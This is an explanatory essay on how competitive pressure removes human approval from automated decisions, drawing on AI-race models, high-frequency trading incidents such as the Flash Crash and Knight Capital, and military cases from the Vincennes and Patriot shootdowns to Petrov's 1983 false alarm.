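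When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety slightly improves a team's chance of beating a rival but makes a disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and two teams that would hate a rival's success as much as a disaster (*e* = 1), each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent, because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to care about the safety of its own AI. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

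Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leader can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it must give up most of them when the other team is close behind.

Human approval is one precaution that such a team might drop. But the model describes a single race for a single prize, in which less safety always brings more speed. It fits the decisive lead that Karnofsky expected in 2011 much better than it fits two shops that will both stay in business and keep competing.

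In later models, too, crowded races are more dangerous. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a loss shared by all the competitors cancels out of each one's decision. Likewise, in the table, when B has cut approval and errors hurt both firms, A loses 2 whatever it does, so that loss cannot affect its choice.

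However, a shared loss does not cancel out when a firm's own restraint would prevent it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more as their technology advances, but each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low (a shared harm below 1 in the table), each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. When the risk is high (a shared harm above 1), each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

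The same economists found a third possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down and speed up again. If the risk is high enough, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a while, including itself. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that never slowed down kept racing, although slowing down would have reduced its expected earnings by only about 1.5 per cent.

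### Rewards, harm and visibility

Whether firms in an industry will follow a rival that cuts approval depends on how much the fastest firm wins. Suppose the only firm to cut approval earned 6 instead of 4, before paying for its errors, and the slower firm earned nothing. A charge of 2 for errors would leave the faster firm with 4, still more than the 3 it earned with approval, so the charge would no longer protect approval as it did in the table. Trading comes close to this extreme when several firms want the same trade and only the fastest gets it. By contrast, a plumber whose AI agent replies to customers an hour late may lose only one job in fifty.

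Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared harm. In the model, three competing AI labs pass through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of this gap in risk, averaged over the order in which the two effects are removed. That share is 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as assumed, which partly builds in the importance of the prize. In the model, a single lab that slows down to lead by example achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals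 slow down only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

Who pays for the errors also matters. The charge of 2 protects approval only if more than half of it falls on the firm that cut the step, and courts, insurers and customers may not make that happen. A firm also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing £50 million of damage, and that a person would catch half of such cases. Checking the action is worth £250 to society, but only £5 to a firm worth £1 million, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. If approval costs £10, a firm that applies the break-even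 rule correctly will drop it.

Finally, rivals need to see each other's choices if they are to keep each other from cutting. Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma can both keep approval if they meet repeatedly and each threatens to cut permanently once the other does. With the table's numbers, a firm that cuts secretly gains 1 a round until its rival responds, then loses 1 a round for as long as the contest lasts. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, cutting doesn't pay when the rival responds within six rounds, but it does when the secret lasts for seven. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for AI firms that hide their newest systems until release. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can survive a short delay before rivals find out but not a long one.

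Information about rivals' conduct supports restraint. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information adds to the danger, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are, and so how close the race is, but cannot respond to each other's precautions as the race goes on. Even information about conduct has limits. *Racing to Ruin* includes a case in which firms trust each other so little that they race until disaster strikes.

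Rivals can find it hard to tell whether people really review a firm's decisions. If a firm answers every request within a second, even at three in the morning, it has plainly stopped waiting for a person, and rivals can discover this by sending it a request. But a firm whose reviewers approve decisions without really checking them may look from outside like one whose reviewers are quick and careful. A rival that suspects the reviewers aren't really checking has a reason to cut its own checks, even if the suspicion is wrong.

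## What happened to human decisions in high-frequency trading?

In high-frequency trading, firms use computers to buy and sell shares and other securities thousands of times a day, often holding them for only seconds. People choose the software's strategy and how much money it may risk, and they can switch it off, but nobody approves individual trades. People used to agree to every trade themselves, so these markets offer some evidence of how human approval disappears, what replaces it, and what happens when the replacement fails.

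### From trading floors to servers

*Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how traders used to trade face to face on trading floors, by voice and hand signal. On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock also had a specialist, who matched buyers with sellers and had a duty to step in when one side was missing. Several people handled an order, and any of them could ask whether the customer really meant to sell a million shares at that price.

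Electronic exchanges first automated the matching of buyers with sellers. An exchange's computer keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book, and pairs them by a fixed rule, usually price-time priority. Under this rule, the best price trades first, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. A person could still decide on every order and enter it by hand, but a trader who hesitated would queue behind everyone who had already offered the same price.

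Firms then automated the decisions as well. By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A market maker continually offers to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. If it buys a share for £9.99 and sells it for £10.01, it earns 2p. But if good news lifts the share's value to £10.10, the market maker can lose money quickly, because anyone can buy at £10.01 until it changes its price. A person might be able to update prices fast enough for one stock, but not for three hundred.

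Firms had reasons to automate besides speed. The same paper cites early research in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative. Software that quotes three hundred stocks is also probably cheaper than a room full of specialists. Firms would probably have automated much of this work even if no rival had been faster, so the decline of human market makers doesn't measure how much competition for speed contributed to it.

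People kept the decisions that come before and after individual trades. For example, the managers of an investment fund might decide to sell $4 billion of securities and let an algorithm choose the timing and size of each order. The managers are out of the loop for each order, but they chose the algorithm's instructions and can cancel the rest of the sale.

### A race among machines

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies what firms gain by being slightly faster than each other. Its main example uses two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies: the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. Their prices normally move together, but according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the correlation breaks down completely over intervals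 as short as a millisecond.

When the E-mini's price rises, SPY is briefly still on sale at the old price. The first firm to notice can buy SPY, sell the E-mini and keep the difference, a practice called latency arbitrage. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the opportunities were as profitable at the end of the period as at the beginning.

Competition raised the speed that a firm needed without eliminating these profits, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Rivals would normally reduce such profits by offering better prices, but the size of the gap between the E-mini and SPY depends on how far one price has moved before the other, which faster computers don't change. If SPY is a cent too cheap on 10,000 shares, the first firm to arrive earns the whole $100, whether it takes 97 milliseconds or 7, and slower firms earn nothing.

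Even a firm that never does this needs to be fast. When the E-mini's price rises, a market maker with an old offer to sell SPY has to cancel it before someone else accepts it. The exchange processes messages one at a time. If five equally fast firms respond, one trying to cancel and four trying to buy, the market maker will lose about four times in five. It covers these losses by charging everyone, including investors, a wider spread. Every firm also pays for speed, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, the first game in the previous section's table.

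People had already stopped competing for these trades by 2005, when Budish and colleagues' measurements begin. The typical opportunity then lasted 97 milliseconds, less than half the quarter-second a person needs to press a button, so only machines were competing as it fell to 7 milliseconds. This is good evidence that firms keep competing for speed after removing humans, but it doesn't show why they removed them.

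Most market data also leave out orders that arrived too late, so they don't show who lost a race. On the Chicago exchange CME, orders often reach the matching system within microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation for this timing but cannot confirm it from public data.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) got around this problem by using London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their sample held 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by NBER, the American economic research body that circulated the paper. For the hundred largest companies, they found about one race per minute in each stock, or roughly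 50,000 a day across all of them. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume.

Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of race wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage acts as a tax on trading of about 0.5 basis points, or 0.005 per cent, and that eliminating it through market design would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, although they extrapolate well beyond their 43 days of London data to get that figure.

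Judging by these numbers, the claim that rivals must follow or lose seems to apply only to some traders. A pension fund that buys £1 million of shares pays about £50 because of the race, and it can afford that even if its committee spends a month discussing the purchase. Only the firms trying to win the races need to respond in microseconds, and slower investors can stay in the market by paying them a small amount.

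### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. The US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. According to their joint report, the European debt crisis had already made prices move sharply that day and left fewer offers than usual in the order books.

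At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used an algorithm whose main instruction was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. If the market had traded 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if the market had traded 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700. The instruction set no minimum price or duration for the sale.

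High-frequency firms and longer-term investors bought some of these contracts. Other traders bought E-minis while selling SPY or individual shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency firms didn't want to hold many contracts for long, so they sold them again, often to each other. The same contracts could change hands many times, which investigators compared to a game of hot potato. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the algorithm sold faster when volume rose.

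By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell rapidly. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how this pause worked. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. The exchange's software pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

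When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long enough to cancel an order by hand but not to work out why the market is collapsing. An automated check triggered it by applying a limit that people had set beforehand, so nobody at the exchange had to decide to call it.

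The disorder lasted longer in individual shares, which kept trading during the E-mini pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) did not appear until 18 May.

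### Did the fast traders cause it?

In a survey that June, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides about the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, mentions that survey but reports that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

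Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified accounts that traded often but never held much, and classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices changed.

For the high-frequency traders, this relationship was statistically the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but it changed for the slower market makers. The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell from about 34 to 29 per cent, so they hadn't all left the market.

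However, while traditional market makers tend to buy when the price is falling, the high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds as prices rose and to sell in the same seconds as prices fell. They also never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, compared with a planned sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. The slower market makers kept their contracts until after the pause.

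So fast traders could have done nothing unusual and still made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that the trading caused the price changes, since each affects the other. Researchers also disagree about the large sale. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were of that kind.

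It is also unclear whether human traders would have done better. Floor traders and specialists had limited money and nerve too, and share prices fell much further in the crash of October 1987, when people still did much of the trading. The stronger complaint against automation is that a person selling the contracts by hand would probably have noticed that buyers were disappearing and slowed down. But an algorithm with a minimum price would probably have slowed down too. The people who chose the selling algorithm's instructions had not set one, and the software sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes before anyone corrected this.

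### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its staff could see but not diagnose in time. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

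Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to different exchanges. An old function in the software, Power Peg, had counted the shares bought or sold so that the router would stop when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

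In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Between about 8:00 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

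When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the opening of the market in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one had come from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't show the limits on each account, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

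Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they acted on a wrong diagnosis and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made the problem worse, because those servers also still had Power Peg and began to make the same mistake as the eighth.

Knight's staff were on the loop, able to stop the router, and had 45 minutes to do so. Disconnecting a system takes much less time than understanding what is wrong with it, but they had no procedure telling them when to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on this. Without it, an employee who disconnected the router might have feared being blamed for stopping a large part of the firm's business if the problem turned out to be a display error.

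Knight limited the account to $2 million in positions, but no software enforced the limit. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Enforcing the limit automatically would probably have stopped the orders within seconds, long before a person could have read the screen.

Having a person approve each order would not have been a good remedy either, because any one of the 4 million trades would have looked like an ordinary purchase of a few shares. The human check that mattered came earlier, when the technician installed the code. According to the SEC, double-checking the installation could have found the missing server. This might have taken an hour and would not have delayed any trades.

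### Putting delay and control back

Since 2010, regulators and exchanges have restored some control over automated trading without bringing back human approval of trades. The main US safeguard against a broker's own mistakes is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. A broker's systems must block orders that exceed set price or size limits, appear to be duplicates, or would take the firm or a customer over a set capital limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

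The SEC's Market Access Rule replaced human approval with automated checks and made a named person responsible for them. Before the rule, competition for speed had put pressure on automated checks too, and some brokers gave fast-trading customers "naked access", which let their orders reach an exchange without passing through the broker's checks. A delay of a few microseconds doesn't matter to most investors, but it can make a trader lose a race that lasts ten microseconds. Because the rule applied to all brokers, they could add the delay without falling behind each other.

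The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, mostly by listing the controls it already had, and the chief executive had signed a certificate that didn't state that the firm complied. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

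In the minutes after the checks fail, exchanges and brokers can use a kill switch to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. An automatic switch triggers at a set limit, such as a maximum loss. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. Someone has to be willing to press a manual switch, and that person would face the same difficulty as Knight's staff.

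Trading pauses protect the whole market from price moves that no single firm's checks would catch. In May 2010, the SEC chairman told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges to limit how far a single stock's price could move before trading paused. The SEC later approved limit up-limit down, a system that prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price and halts trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. US markets also have circuit breakers that stop trading in all shares after a very large market fall. Those halts can last many minutes, which gives people time to look for an error, find more money or decide to buy.

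A speed bump is a much shorter delay. IEX, an American exchange, introduced one that slowed orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. This gave the exchange time to update certain prices before the fastest traders reached them. The delay is far too short for a person to notice, but it is tens of times longer than the races in London.

Budish and colleagues proposed a larger change, the frequent batch auction. An exchange would collect orders for a set period, such as a tenth of a second, and then complete them together at a single price, regardless of which arrived first. Suppose the fastest firm is 100 microseconds ahead of a market maker. Under continuous trading, it can use that lead every time the price moves. With an auction every tenth of a second, the lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, which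 is a thousandth of the time. If several firms then try to buy the same outdated offer, they have to outbid each other, which raises the price and removes most of the profit.

In a letter to the CFTC in 2013, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because each auction would gather more offers. They added that the design of continuous markets relies on the false assumption that computers are infinitely fast. But *Minimalist Market Design* reports that major exchanges had not adopted the proposal, although some had tested related ideas. One possible reason is that exchanges sell fast connections and data, and would lose customers if the race for speed ended.

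An auction every tenth of a second would still be too fast for a person to approve each trade. The auctions are meant to stop firms from wasting money on speed, and they could fully achieve that without returning any trading decisions to humans.

### How far the comparison goes

Market making comes close to meeting all six premises of the argument from competition. The software was good enough, waiting lost firms money, the fastest firm took the trade, rivals automated, slower market makers had to follow or leave, and nobody with the power to preserve human approval did so. As the argument predicts, people stopped approving individual trades. But trading also has features that made human approval unusually easy to give up.

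Most trades are small and alike. Suppose a typical order puts £5 at risk and one order in a hundred is bad. By the break-even rule, a person who caught every bad order would save the firm 5p an order, enough to pay for 12 seconds of attention at £15 an hour. A single air strike or deletion of a company's customer records can do great harm, so checking each one is worth far more. Knight's loss came from millions of harmless-looking orders, and limits on the total protect against that danger better than approving each order.

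Trading firms also learn within seconds or hours whether a trade made money, and they can try new software with small sums over thousands of trades before risking more. An army, by contrast, may never find out whether the person its software picked out was a combatant. But even trading firms learn little about rare failures from ordinary results. Knight's router worked well every day until someone switched on an untested function.

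Trading limits are easy to write down because the main risks are measured in prices, quantities and amounts of capital, and this should help with AI agents that trade. The market access rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so an agent that sends orders this way should face the same checks as a person. But an agent might also choose the strategy, which is one of the decisions people had kept. A cap on its orders would reduce the damage from a bad strategy but wouldn't reveal that the strategy was bad. It is harder to say what number to limit for an agent that answers customers' letters or edits software.

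The greatest difference may be that in trading, one authority can slow all the competitors at once. All trading in the E-mini takes place on one exchange, so when its software paused the market for five seconds, no trader could use the pause to get ahead of another in that contract. The SEC can also impose the same checks on every US broker. Slowing everyone is harder when the same share trades on several exchanges, since a pause on one may send traders to the others. A regulator can also decline to act, as seems to have happened with frequent batch auctions. But rival armies have no common regulator, and AI companies in different countries answer to several, each with power over only some of the competitors.

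## What did missile defence and nuclear warning do with human approval?

For decades, some warships and air defence batteries have been able to fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The nuclear powers also face short deadlines and dangerous rivals, but as far as outsiders know, they have kept a person in the decision to launch. Armed forces have rivals and no common regulator, so they would probably have automated most of their weapons by now if speed were the only consideration.

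### Seconds to shoot

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. A missile that skims the waves may stay below the ship's horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, it reaches the ship 83 seconds later. It crosses the last two kilometres, roughly where the gun can hit it, in less than seven seconds. A missile three times as fast crosses them in just over two seconds.

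In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself. The crew decide when to switch that mode on, and they can stop the gun. A sailor could press a "fire" button within two seconds, but he could hardly learn anything in that time that the radar had not already measured, so waiting for his approval would delay the shot without improving it.

Aegis, a US Navy combat system, works over much longer distances. Crews prepare packages of automated behaviour for it before a deployment. It can follow many aircraft and missiles at once, and the ship's captain can approve each launch or let the system fire within preset limits. Patriot does a similar job on land, where its batteries of missile launchers protect troops and bases.

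With Aegis and Patriot, the number of targets can matter more than the speed of each one. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to assess each, he can approve shots at only six. The other fourteen get through unless the system fires without him. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

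In all three systems the crew still choose the mode, decide when a threat justifies it, and watch for mistakes. By the break-even rule, automatic fire makes sense when delay could mean losing the ship and a wrong shot would hit only empty sea, but less sense when many airliners or friendly jets are nearby.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire and turned the firing key himself. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the operators' consoles had shown.

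The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The ship's radar detected it immediately, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, an operator reported an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, a system known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Aegis never linked the signal to the airliner, but the crew began to call the airliner an F-14.

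Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. It kept coming and didn't answer radio warnings, which the pilot probably never heard. At 20 miles Rogers' air-defence adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Then a crew member began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, although the crew member's own console showed it climbing. The adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

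About seven minutes had passed since the radar first detected the airliner. Rogers had known about it for three minutes and 40 seconds, while also directing a gun battle and dealing with a jammed gun. A sharp turn at 30 knots had sent loose equipment falling around the control room. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the man who reported the descent had unconsciously fitted what he saw to the attack he expected.

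The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that if Rogers had relied only on its data he "might not have engaged". Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying towards the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. The American military was investigating its own conduct, and the inquiry recommended no disciplinary action and assigned part of the blame to Iran. But its account of the crew's errors is unflattering, and the tapes support it.

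An automatic Aegis might not have saved the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had claimed the system could identify an aircraft's type. Someone would have had to write a rule for when it should fire. A rule to fire at any aircraft that came from that airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have killed the same passengers. Requiring the aircraft to be descending as well would have spared them, but Crowe noted that an attacker at the airliner's height and distance could still have struck the ship.

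The simpler remedy was to show the captain data the ship already had. His large screens didn't display altitude, so he depended on what people told him. The investigators recommended an option to display it, and Crowe suggested indicating whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Either change would have let Rogers check the report at a glance and kept him in the loop.

### The Patriot shootdowns

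In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board, crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

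A Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on many kinds of missile available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. It did not respond to the battery's request for an encrypted identification code, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. The battery also did not have the codes loaded for a simpler identification system that all the coalition's aircraft used.

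The crew's display showed a missile coming directly at them, and they had about one minute to act. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little information about what else was in the air. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they did. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

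People still had formal control. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that operators were in the loop for both shootdowns and had the final authority to fire. They count the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little such evidence, and a person can catch a computer's mistake only with information the computer lacks or time to find it.

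More people would not necessarily have helped. In the F/A-18 case, the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all looking at similar data, their agreement added little evidence that they were right.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado even if the crew's judgement had been no better. The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In principle, software could also hold fire until the last moment at which a shot would still work. But if the target had been a missile, waiting would have put the crew's lives at risk.

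Patriot also faced far fewer enemy missiles than the Army had trained its crews to expect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones over the whole campaign, and almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. With 900 incoming missiles and the same number of friendly flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong.

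The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the number of mistakes a crew had to catch. Ding (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to earlier software choices by procurement officials and contractors. With Patriot, the contractors had too little contact with the soldiers who would use the system. Ding doesn't deny that the crews made errors, but decisions taken years earlier made some of those errors much easier to make.

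A person on the loop can also be slow to stop a mistake. During the Houthi missile attacks on shipping, a US Navy crew shot down one of the Navy's own jets after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Someone asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting. *Five minutes of chaos*, in Air Force Times, quotes investigators' finding that the officer on watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Like the staff at Knight Capital, he had the authority to intervene but did not use it promptly.

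### Minutes to launch

A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Officers have to detect an attack, check the warning and reach the head of state, who might then have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads can destroy them on the ground.

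This looks like a good case for automation. The deadline is short, the rival is hostile, and a leader who takes too long may lose part of the arsenal. But whether it is worth launching before the warheads land depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the chance that the warning is real, *W* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *F* the loss from launching on a false alarm. Launching early makes sense only if

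*r* × *W* > (1 − *r*) × *F*.

*F*, the harm from launching on a false alarm, is enormous because the launch would start a nuclear war. *W*, the harm from waiting when the attack is real, is much smaller if the country can still retaliate afterwards, for instance from submarines at sea. If the warning is as likely to be false as real, launching early makes sense only if *W* is larger than *F*. At 99 per cent certainty that the attack is real, *W* still has to exceed about one per cent of *F*.

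When both sides can retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability, neither gains much by launching faster, because the slower side can still destroy the faster one. The third premise of the argument from competition therefore fails here. A nuclear power with missiles hidden at sea can still carry out its threat an hour late, whereas a trading firm that is a microsecond late gets nothing.

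Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will find automation more attractive. They cite Chinese officials' fear that an American attack could disarm the country before its sensors detected it. By their account, American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. China has invested heavily in AI that helps people recognise an attack sooner. That is different from letting AI launch missiles, but it gives software more influence over what those people believe.

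### Petrov's guess

One night in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was responsible for alerting the leadership. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov later said that he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported a malfunction.

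His estimate of even odds fits the inequality above, because wrongly reporting an attack would have been far worse than wrongly calling a real one a malfunction. If he dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would lose some minutes, and other sensors might still detect the missiles. If he reported a false one, leaders who already feared an American first strike would have to decide whether to believe him.

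Petrov knew things about the world that were not in the satellite data. He told reporters that a real first strike would surely have involved more than five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software would struggle to make this kind of judgement. There is no data from real nuclear surprise attacks to train it on, and anyone writing rules instead can't be sure what the signs of an attack would be.

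The story is easy to overstate, because Petrov was deciding whether to pass on a warning, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done with it. The account also relies heavily on his own memory. His scepticism was partly luck, since another officer might have believed the same siren and screen. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a system should report what it has measured, in this case a flash, instead of announcing a missile strike. The officer would then need an extra moment to interpret the flash, but would be less likely to accept the machine's conclusion as fact.

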